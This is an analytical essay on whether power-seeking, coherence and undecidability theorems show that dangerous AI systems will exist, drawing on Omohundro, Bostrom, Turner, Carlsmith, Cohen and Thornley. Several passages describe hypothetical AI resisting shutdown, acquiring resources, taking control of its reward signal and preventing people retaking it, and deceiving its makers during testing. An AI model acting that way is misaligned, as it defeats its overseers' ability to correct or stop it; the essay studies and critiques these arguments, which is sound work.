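# Whether theorems about optimisers show that dangerous AI systems will exist

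## Optimisers, power and the prediction at issue

An optimiser is a system that searches over actions or plans and picks those that score highest on some objective. Route-planning software and chess engines are examples. Since 2008, several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that a capable enough optimiser would resist shutdown and gather resources under almost any objective, because it could achieve more if it kept running and had more resources. Others have since proved theorems about optimising agents with similar conclusions, and people now cite those theorems as evidence that dangerous AI systems will exist.

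Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, writes that theorists developed some of the theorems because informal arguments had failed to persuade. By contrast, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, write that a formal theory might clarify a dispute between researchers who expected intelligent agents to seek power and others who attributed that worry to anthropomorphism. Their theory concerns a simple kind of mathematical model, and one small example can introduce most of the vocabulary.

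### A robot, two rooms and an off switch

A robot in a hall can enter the workshop, enter the library or switch itself off, and each choice is permanent. The hall, the workshop, the library and "off" are the four states, and the robot's choices are its actions. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* sets out the standard terms, in which the robot is the agent and everything outside it is the environment.

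Each action in each state has a set of probabilities for the next state. If the workshop door sticks one time in five, the action "enter the workshop" leads to the workshop with probability 0.8 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state. A model with this property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

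A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. The robot has only one real decision to make, so it has three policies to choose from (leaving aside any that toss a coin). Ranking them takes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Suppose the workshop gets 3, the library 2, and the hall and "off" get 0, and that at every tick of a clock the robot collects the number of the state it is in. Since the clock never stops, either room would yield an infinite total, and the totals could not tell the rooms apart. Discounting deals with this. A reward one tick ahead counts for γ times its face value, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, a reward two ticks ahead counts for γ² times its face value, and so on. The total is then

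R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the state now, s₁ the state one tick later, and R gives the reward of each. With γ = 0.9 and a door that never sticks, the workshop is worth 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 27, the library 18 and switching off 0. If the door does stick one time in five, the robot sometimes has to try again, and the expected total (the average over what might happen, weighted by probability) drops to about 26.3. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected discounted total. In both cases it sends the robot to the workshop.

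The choice of γ can determine which room the robot should choose. If a corridor with reward 0 is added between the hall and the workshop, the robot reaches the workshop a tick later. At γ = 0.9 the workshop is still worth more than the library, by 24.3 to 18, but at γ = 0.5 the library is worth more, by 2 to 1.5. The two are equal at γ = 2/3. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation of γ, in which the agent runs a fixed risk, 1 − γ, at every step of dropping permanently into a "death" state with no reward. A robot with γ = 0.9 therefore plans exactly as if it had a one in ten chance of breaking down for good at each tick.

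Staying on is optimal for this robot only because of the numbers chosen. If an engineer who wants it idle assigns a reward of 5 to the "off" state, switching off is worth 45 and becomes optimal. The original reward of 0 was also a choice. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the common practice of counting the reward function and the discount factor as parts of the MDP. Turner and colleagues leave them out and start from what they call a rewardless MDP. The states, actions and transitions then stay fixed while the objective varies, so they can ask what optimal behaviour looks like across many objectives at once.

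An agent can follow an optimal policy without being an optimiser. The engineer could do the sums above on paper and wire the robot to roll into the workshop whenever it is in the hall. The robot would then behave optimally without comparing plans. Conversely, a robot that compares plans using a faulty map is an optimiser, but it may end up in the wrong room. A theorem about optimal policies describes which behaviour would score highest, but not how a machine might come to behave that way.

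### How developers make current systems

The AI systems that people now worry about are mostly language models, which developers train in stages. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. In pre-training, developers adjust the parameters of a large neural network so that it gives high probability to the text in an enormous collection, much of it from the web. They commonly then fine-tune it on prompts that people have paired with good responses. Next they use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the older form of this stage, the score reflects human preferences and an episode consists of one prompt and one response, which makes it an MDP with a single step. *The Alignment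 Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) took pre-training plus reinforcement learning from human feedback as its working model of how developers would reach human-level AI. Developers have since added much longer episodes, in which the model calls a search engine or runs a program, reads the result and continues. The reward may arrive only when the task is complete, for instance when code passes its tests. Users run the finished model in the same sort of loop, with access to tools.

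The terms used for the robot also apply to these systems, with some adjustment. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the language model as a policy, but one that gives probabilities for actions, whereas the robot's rule specified a single action. The model also observes only part of the state, such as an error message or a page of search results, and has to act on that. Researchers call this a partially observable MDP.

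A more important difference for what follows is that the robot's reward function defined which policy was best, whereas a language model's reward function is used to train it. Training produces a set of parameters, but it does not guarantee that they amount to an optimal policy for the training reward, or that the model searches for high reward when it runs. Ngo and colleagues treat it as an open question how far networks of this general kind plan towards internally represented goals, though they point to evidence that the components of such planning can occur.

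### The instrumental convergence thesis

The prediction is older than the power-seeking theorems. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that certain "drives" would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". By a drive he meant a tendency that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly against its goal, and it will act to prevent that. It will also want space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost every goal, and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the survival argument to a single conditional about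 chess.

The argument is easy because Omohundro assumes a good deal at the start. In the lecture he defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. "Any design" therefore covers any internal construction, whether neural networks or theorem provers, provided the system already pursues a goal this way. If such a system has a goal it can serve only while running, it will resist shutdown, at least where resisting works and has little downside.

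He does argue that advanced systems will end up like this. His argument comes from economics, where a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. He says others can exploit an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never getting anywhere it likes better. A system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws before anyone exploited them, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

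Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. He separates an agent's final goals from its instrumental ones, which it pursues as means to something else. His list of means that serve a wide range of final goals includes survival, resources, better technology, better cognition and protecting the final goals from change. He argues that if an agent has a goal that extends into the future, then in many scenarios it can make success more likely by still being there to act. So it has a reason now to ensure its survival, even if it places no value on survival itself. A modest goal does not necessarily remove the incentive to gather resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to do so.

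Bostrom qualifies these claims more than people who cite him tend to. A program that can copy itself may have little use for the survival of any particular copy. Agents that can't expand easily, or that have equally powerful rivals, may not benefit from gathering more resources. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, which people don't feel about filing a tax return even though doing so helps with most of what they want to do in life.

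His formal statement of the thesis moves, in one sentence, from a claim about what would serve an agent's goals to a forecast of what agents will do. He first claims that, across many different goals and situations, attaining certain instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". He then presents this as "implying" that these values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

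Showing that a means is useful does not show that an AI system will pursue it. A law degree would help with many ambitions, but most people who have those ambitions never get one, some because they haven't thought of it and others because they have better uses for the time and money. Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice a useful means. But an agent that notices one may still reject it because it takes too many resources or conflicts with other goals. A given system may also have no final goal that it pursues from one situation to the next. Thorstad treats usefulness and pursuit as separate claims, and observes that many later writers state only the usefulness claim when they define instrumental convergence. That makes it easy to mistake a proof that something is useful for a proof that machines will pursue it.

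### Dangerous systems and the question about theorems

A system that pursues self-preservation and resources can be harmless. A robot vacuum cleaner does both when it returns to its charger before the battery dies, and its owner wants it to. The prediction at issue is that dangerous systems will exist, where a dangerous system is one that can cause serious harm against its operators' wishes and is disposed to do so in conditions it will encounter.

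The definition requires both ability and propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has the opportunity. A toy robot that rams anyone who reaches for its switch has the propensity but little ability, while most locksmiths are able to burgle houses but have no tendency to. The phrase about operators' wishes excludes systems that do harm because someone told them to, which is a real but separate problem. The phrase about conditions excludes dispositions that only an extremely unusual input would trigger, but includes behaviour that never appeared in testing and will appear in use. Serious harm is much less severe than the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the outcome in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version of the argument.

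The question is whether any theorem establishes that dangerous systems exist or that somebody will build them, and, if none does, what is missing. Two families of theorems are candidates. Coherence theorems link conditions on an agent's preferences, or its avoidance of sure losses, to behaving as if it maximised expected utility. Omohundro's exploitation argument draws on these theorems. Power-seeking theorems assume that an agent optimises and show that, under stated conditions, most objectives favour actions that keep more options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The best known of these are by Turner and colleagues, who make "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

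## What kind of claim a theorem can support

A proof about optimal policies is a different sort of claim from a prediction about the future, so Turner and colleagues could prove their theorems without saying when power-seeking might become plausible. Arguments about dangerous AI mix at least four sorts of claim, and the example of the robot in the hall is simple enough to show how they differ.

A possibility claim is a claim that something with a given property could exist. In symbols it is ∃x D(x), or "there is an x with property D", where x ranges over everything that anyone could in principle build. One example is enough to prove it. If a robot's rewards are 3 for the workshop, 2 for the library and 0 for "off", it does best by staying on, so such a robot is possible.

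A conditional result has the form ∀x (A(x) → B(x)), or "for every x, if x meets assumptions A, then x behaves in way B". For example, any robot in the hall that follows an optimal policy, and gets a higher reward in one of the rooms than in the "off" state, will stay on. That would be true even if nobody ever built a robot. Similarly, anyone who runs a mile in under three minutes breaks the world record, though nobody has done it and perhaps nobody can.

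A majority claim is about how many members of a set have a property. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 0 to the workshop, the library and "off". "Off" gets the 3 in only two of them, so staying on is optimal under the other four. When the set is infinite, what "most" means depends on how someone chooses to weigh its members.

A forecast adds a date and a reference to the actual world: ∃x (somebody builds x by 2040, and x has property D). "Dangerous systems will exist" is a forecast, although people often leave out the date.

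Mathematics alone can't turn any of the other three into a forecast. A conditional result needs the premise that somebody will build something that meets its assumptions. A majority claim needs a premise about how the actual member is chosen. Almost every ordering of a pack of cards is a jumble, but a new pack comes sorted because the factory doesn't pick the order at random. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes this objection to theorems that assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. If most rearrangements of a good reward function are bad, designers need to use judgement, but a forecast depends on what happens when they do. Perhaps they will find it hard to choose well, but showing that would take a separate argument.

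### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as he formulated it in 2014, is that a system could in principle combine almost any degree of intelligence with any final goal. It answers a common objection to the idea of a dangerous superintelligence, that anything so clever would see that harming people is wrong. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, illustrates the thesis with a variant of chess in which players try to lose. Someone who kept improving a program at this game would not expect it to realise that it ought to be winning, or reducing poverty, even if it learned exactly what people mean by "good".

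The reassuring response is that every sufficiently intelligent system would have decent goals. One possible counterexample refutes that universal claim, so it is enough to show that an intelligent system could lack decent goals, but this doesn't support a forecast that such systems will exist. Carlsmith adds a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers, that intelligence and good goals could be independent in principle and still be strongly correlated in practice. Developers train language models on human writing and then on human preferences, which could make some combinations of intelligence and goals far more common than others.

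Evidence about such correlations has to come from real systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a model he describes as far from the best, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that training on human text produces a grasp of morality along with other abilities, although a chat reply is weak evidence about what a system would do with real resources. Neither answer would have refuted the orthogonality thesis, which is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible.

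### Undecidability and containment

Some researchers have used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Their central term is "decidable", and *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives the standard definition, under which a set of numbers is decidable if some machine halts on every input and outputs 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else. Every program is a string of code, so one can number the programs and ask whether the set of harmful ones is decidable.

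*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure solves it in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker and wanted to know whether a program T halts on an input I. They could write a new program that runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program would do harm if T halts, and would never reach the harmful step if T runs for ever, so checking it for harm would settle whether T halts. Since no procedure can settle that for every T and I, there is no perfect harm-checker.

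*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct argument to build intuition. An adversary with a copy of the checker can write a program that contains the copy, runs it on the program's own code, and then does the opposite of the verdict. Whichever answer the checker gives about that program is wrong.

The theorem states that for every checker there is some program on which it fails. That program can differ from one checker to another, and no single program makes every checker fail. This is because a checker that always answers "harmful" and one that always answers "harmless" are both useless, yet for any given program one of them is right. The difficulty is knowing which one.

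The proof also doesn't depend on the behaviour being harmful, so it gives no reason to expect harm. If the new program watered a plant instead of doing harm, the proof would show that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will water a plant. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general version in 1953. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of input-output behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this theorem to AI alignment and notes that it doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states.

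Alfonseca and colleagues don't claim that every program is unpredictable. They observe that people run billions of programs with no formal proof of safety and are confident, for practical purposes, that their phones won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that one can assume the same "practical safety" for a superintelligence, and their argument depends on the extra assumption that such a machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not, in their view, be restricted in this way.

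Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed this step in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They pointed out that Pythagoras' theorem is provable even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers study particular programs, which they can write to be easier to check, and formal verification has already worked for an operating system. The researchers also rejected the extra assumption, because developers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

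Developers could avoid the theorem by building only systems that always halt, but many of today's agents write and run code as a normal part of their work, so developers are mostly not doing this. Melo and colleagues explain that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each input. If its inputs are L bits long, one could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them. A method that needs less computation is to run an automatic judge on each output and substitute a harmless dummy for any output it rejects. Putting the network in an open-ended loop, as agent software does, removes the guarantee that the system will halt, but a hard limit on the number of steps restores it. Melo and colleagues concede that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. They also answer the objection that real computers escape the theorem because their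 memory is finite. Checking a finite computer exhaustively takes a much bigger computer, which then needs checking itself.

Even a claim about one particular program can be unprovable in a given system of axioms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* draws this conclusion from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, arguing that any consistent framework rich enough to reason about safety leaves some true statements about it unprovable. This does not show whether the system that a company is about to release is one of those cases.

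Undecidability matters to a forecast of dangerous systems mainly because developers who can't certify a system have to rely on imperfect checks, and may release a dangerous one without realising it. How often that happens depends on how many of the systems they build are dangerous, which no undecidability theorem establishes.

### Agents that interfere with their own reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* for a conditional conclusion that is much closer to a prediction of harm. They consider an idealised agent that has to work out its goal from what it observes. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might send it a high reward whenever the kitchen is clean. The robot could hypothesise that reward depends on the state of the kitchen, or that it depends on the signal arriving, whatever causes it to arrive. Both hypotheses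 fit everything the robot has seen.

The robot could test whether its reward depends on a clean kitchen or on the signal by sending itself the signal while the kitchen is dirty. A high reward would be evidence against the kitchen hypothesis. No such test can count against the signal hypothesis, because every reward reaches the robot as a signal. An agent that runs the test therefore has a reason to take control of the signal and then to stop people from taking it back. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete humans for resources such as energy.

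The paper has six numbered assumptions, and four of them are plainly empirical. The agent must form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does, including about where its reward comes from. Training a language model on a reward doesn't settle whether it does this. The agent must also be likely to understand what it would gain and lose by learning more, and to act rationally on that. It must have no strong built-in bias against the signal hypothesis, and this could vary with its training. For a program that has been exposed only to chessboards, "reward comes from winning" might be far simpler than any hypothesis about a computer's memory. Finally, the experiment must sacrifice little reward, which may not be true for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes.

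The remaining two assumptions are harder to test. The first is that an agent with enough kinds of action available can probably achieve a feat if we can't conceive of a theoretical argument that the feat is impossible. This is more a rule about who bears the burden of proof than an observation. The second is that a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win. If "sufficiently advanced" means "advanced enough to win", this is true almost by definition, and the empirical question becomes whether anybody will build such an agent.

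Several of the six assumptions are qualified with "likely" or "probably", so an agent could meet all six and still not behave as described. The strictly logical part of the argument is that no evidence can refute the signal hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues also discuss designs that might avoid the problem, such as agents that care only about the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, and explain their worries about each. In the Oxford account, Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions. If they can, and developers adopt those designs, the harm might never occur even if the argument is correct.

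### How a conditional result enters a forecast

Let A be the event that somebody builds a system that meets a theorem's assumptions, and B the event that some system behaves in the way the theorem describes. The rules of probability give

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given A. A proof that A guarantees B sets P(B | A) to 1 (or very nearly, since proofs contain mistakes and formal terms can fit real machines badly). It does nothing to fix P(A). Two invented values show how much this matters. If P(A) is 0.02, the theorem guarantees only that P(B) is at least 0.02. If P(A) is 0.6, then P(B) is at least 0.6. Two people can accept the same proof, find no fault in each other's logic and end up with forecasts thirty times apart.

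P(A) also determines how much reading the proof should change someone's mind. If a reader already thought, on informal grounds, that B would follow from A with probability 0.8, the proof raises that to 1. Their forecast of B then goes up by 0.12 if P(A) is 0.6, but by only 0.004 if P(A) is 0.02.

A theorem has no bearing on P(B | not A) either. Systems that fall outside its assumptions might behave the same way for other reasons. For example, a bug might stop a program that optimises nothing from shutting down. Suppose the probability of B without A is 0.1. The two forecasts are then about 0.12 and 0.64, and most of the risk in the lower one comes from systems the theorem doesn't cover.

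Stronger assumptions usually make a result easier to prove but less likely to apply. No real machine follows an exactly optimal policy in a complicated world, so a theorem that assumes exact optimality is of little use for predicting real systems unless nearly optimal systems behave in nearly the same way. A theorem can also make its own assumptions less likely to hold, because developers who learn from it that a design causes a particular problem have a reason to avoid that design.

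### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith broke a forecast of existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science, hacking and persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table gives his 2021 figures and adds an assessment, which is not his, of where a theorem could help.

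| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Could a theorem bear on it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | No |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Slightly, if capability brings planning with it |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | In part |
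| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | In part |
| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | No |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | No, since it is largely a judgement of value |

The six figures multiply to about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. Modest increases can double the total, such as raising premises 3, 4 and 5 to 55%, 75% and 50% (these are illustrative numbers, not his). He calls the original figure "highly-unstable" and asks readers to treat all of the numbers as tentative.

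His first four figures multiply to about 14%. This is the closest his argument comes to a probability that dangerous systems will exist. That probability should be higher, because serious harm can fall far short of a trillion dollars and a system need not be an APS system to cause it.

Thorstad identifies premises 3 and 4 as the ones whose usual defences rely on instrumental convergence. People defend premise 3 by saying that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not help, and premise 4 by saying that power is useful for many different goals. If a theorem made both premises certain, which is a far too generous assumption, and the other four figures stayed the same, the total would rise from about 5% to about 20%. The remaining uncertainty would be about whether people can and will build such systems, how far the damage would spread and how bad the result would be.

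A theorem is unlikely to change the probability of premises 3 and 4 that much, because someone could be certain that power is useful for almost any goal and still share Carlsmith's doubts about them. On premise 3, he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would expose many problems before deployment unless a system succeeded in deceiving its makers. On premise 4, he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he notes that companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes.

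### Whether multiplying stages biases the result

Multiplying the probabilities of six moderately likely premises can give the conclusion a low probability, which makes some people suspicious of the method. Carlsmith refers to a discussion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who calls the error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". The objection is that people are bad at estimating the probabilities. The multiplication itself is valid, because the probability that all six premises are true is exactly the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

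One difficulty is that people estimating premise 5 don't fully take in the supposition that deployed AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. In that world, many reassuring assumptions have turned out wrong, and the estimate should take this into account. If people reason from the present world instead, they will treat the premises as less closely connected than they are, and their estimate will be too low.

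Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises can also give too low a result, because people hesitate to give very high probabilities to anything. If an argument has ten premises that each deserve 99%, the product should be about 90%. A cautious person who never goes above 90% would get 35%, and could lower it further by splitting a premise in two.

Carlsmith accepts that these biases are possible but replies that the alternatives have problems too. Some outcomes do depend on many conditions, and anyone who estimates such an outcome directly, or reduces the argument to two premises, may overlook how much has to happen. As a check, he restated the argument in an appendix with fewer premises, and as an argument that things will be fine, and tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions.

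Reversing the argument shows that the hesitation can push an estimate of risk in either direction. If avoiding catastrophe required six things to go right, and our cautious person gave each of them a 90% chance, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%. So a long list of premises doesn't in itself show that an estimate is too low. Whether it is too low depends on which outcome the author broke into stages and whether the individual probabilities are accurate.

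A different objection is that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises were false, and Carlsmith agrees. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or a system that doesn't qualify as APS might seek power anyway. If one accepts his figures, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, and he would add only a percentage point or two for these other routes. He writes that he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of the premises was false.

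## Whether rationality theorems show that capable systems will be optimisers

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent that optimises, so a forecast based on them also requires a separate reason to expect capable systems to be optimisers. The usual reason comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Omohundro gives an informal version of this reason when he argues that others can exploit an agent with circular preferences.

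### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For the robot in the hall, "the workshop with probability 0.8, otherwise the hall" is a lottery, and so is "the library for certain". The theorem has four axioms:

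- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (and similarly for indifference).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.

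An agent's preferences satisfy all four exactly when someone could give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can work out these numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose the robot ranks the workshop above the library and the library above "off". We can set the utility of the workshop to 1 and of "off" to 0, then find the library's utility by offering the robot a choice between the library for certain and a gamble between the other two. If it is indifferent when the gamble gives the workshop a probability of 2/3, the library has a utility of 2/3. These utilities are the rewards of 3, 2 and 0 from the original example, divided by three. The zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

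This result is conditional. It doesn't establish that any machine satisfies the axioms, or that an agent that satisfies them calculates anything. The hard-wired robot doesn't compare plans, but its choices can still satisfy the axioms.

### Money pumps

The standard reason for expecting agents to satisfy the axioms is that violating them can be expensive. Suppose a trading program prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with A, and a dealer offers it C in exchange for A and £1, then B for C and £1, then A for B and £1. The program accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, but £3 less. After a hundred rounds it has lost £300. Decision theorists call this a money pump. The program's strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (refusing every offer) never does worse and sometimes does better.

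The pump works because the program considers one trade at a time. Suppose instead that it knows the dealer will make exactly these three offers and will leave as soon as it refuses one. It can then reason backwards. If it reached the last offer, it would accept, and end with A and £3 less. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between keeping C and ending with A, and since it prefers C, it refuses. So it makes only one trade, paying £1 for a painting it likes better than A. Its preferences are still circular, but this dealer can't exploit them. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps that exploit agents that look ahead, although these need further assumptions about how the agents reason.

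### From avoiding losses to having goals

People who use money pumps to predict the behaviour of AI systems need an argument with roughly these premises:

1. Capable AI systems will avoid sure losses.
2. A system that avoids sure losses behaves as if it maximised expected utility.
3. A system that behaves as if it maximised expected utility pursues goals in the way the power-seeking theorems assume.

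The philosopher Adam Bales examined a closely related argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). According to Harris's summary, the argument requires three claims to be true: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

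A capable system might remain open to sure losses, because a system with circular preferences loses money only if somebody offers it the right trades in the right order. A program that schedules deliveries could have circular preferences over routes for years without meeting anyone who could profit from them. Repairing the preferences might also take more resources than the losses do, an exception that Omohundro allowed for. Developers have a strong incentive to fix losses that show up in use, especially in systems that trade or negotiate. Fixing these would make a system avoid the losses it is likely to encounter, but the axioms apply to every possible pair of lotteries, including pairs the system will never face.

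### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Many people assume that a theorem proves the premise that avoiding sure losses requires maximising expected utility. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no such theorems exist. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem from statistics comes closer, but it gives the desired conclusion only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

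Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose a program has no preference between a violin and a painting, and still has none when £1 is added to the painting. The program has a gap in its preferences, which differs from indifference because an indifferent program would prefer the painting with the extra £1. If it has the painting and £1, it may swap them for the violin, since it doesn't prefer what it is giving up. It may then swap the violin for the painting alone, for the same reason. It has now lost £1 for nothing, which looks like an argument for filling the gap.

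But the program can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. Once it has given up the painting and £1 for the violin, it refuses to trade the violin for the painting alone. It still has no preference between the two objects. If it had started with the violin, it could have kept it or swapped it for the painting. So it avoids this loss without satisfying completeness, and no single utility function represents its preferences.

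After this sequence of trades, the program behaves as if it preferred the violin to the painting, but another sequence would make it behave as if it had the opposite preference. A utility function over objects would have to rank the two the same way whatever had happened before, so the rule has not filled the gap in the program's preferences.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the title plainly wrong and asked for a stronger case against completeness. Another thought that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should cover any result showing that an agent that avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour has some kind of consistency. Many coherence theorems exist on this looser definition, but the argument about AI still needs a theorem showing that agents that avoid sure losses maximise expected utility, without assuming that their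 preferences are complete. Changing the definition doesn't supply that theorem.

Gaps in preferences could also matter for safety. A robot with no preference between shutting down today and shutting down tomorrow would have no reason to use resources just to stay on until tomorrow.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that even if capable systems behaved as if they maximised expected utility, this would not show that they pursue goals, because every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

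Every policy, however strange, maximises some utility function over histories, where a history is the complete record of what an agent has observed and done. To prove this, take any policy and give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy is then certain to get 1, which is the maximum.

For example, suppose somebody connects the robot's motors to a fixed list of random numbers, so that it stands in the hall and twitches. It maximises the utility function that gives 1 to histories in which every twitch matches the list. If its battery dies, all the twitches it has made still match, so the utility is still 1. The robot has no reason to guard its battery or stop anyone from reaching its switch. The axioms allow this robot, but they also allow one that tries to twitch as many times as possible, which would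 have a reason to guard its battery because a dead battery would prevent future twitches.

Utility functions over histories also undermine the money pump argument. The program that pays £3 to get its own painting back might value the series of trades itself, just as people pay for fairground rides that end where they began. Its payments count as a loss only if we assume that it cares only about the paintings and money it ends up with. The theorem rules out no behaviour if preferences may depend on the whole history. It rules out a great deal if we also assume that preferences depend only on how things end up, but that assumption isn't among the four axioms. The assumption also excludes some preferences that people may want an AI system to have, such as a preference for reaching an agreement without lying.

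AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that Shah's argument is technically sound, but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One possible connection is how much a utility function simplifies the description of an agent. "It tries to win" is a much shorter description of a chess program than a list of its moves in every position, and it helps people predict moves they haven't seen. The twitching robot's utility function is just the list of twitches in another form. It seems reasonable to attribute a goal to the chess program and not to the robot, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies equally to both.

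Defenders of the original argument reply that training makes systems outcome-directed. If developers score a system on the results of long tasks, wandering in circles lowers its score, and training will tend to remove that behaviour. This is a plausible reason to expect outcome-directed systems, but it depends on what developers reward and what systems learn from the reward, neither of which follows from a theorem about consistent preferences.

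### Pressure towards coherence

Grace (2021) argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Her claim that there is a force toward goal-directed behavior is weaker than a proof that every capable system has goals. The force is easiest to see in a system that already prefers some outcomes to others.

Suppose a hospital's budgeting software tries to save staff time. It spends £500 to save one hour in the emergency department but won't spend £50 to save an hour in the laboratory. Moving the £500 to the laboratory would lose one hour and gain ten, if each hour saved there costs £50. Anyone who wants to save time would make this change, whatever they want the time for. If the software could modify itself, it would have a reason to do the same. Afterwards it would trade money for hours at a consistent rate, as an agent that maximised expected utility would.

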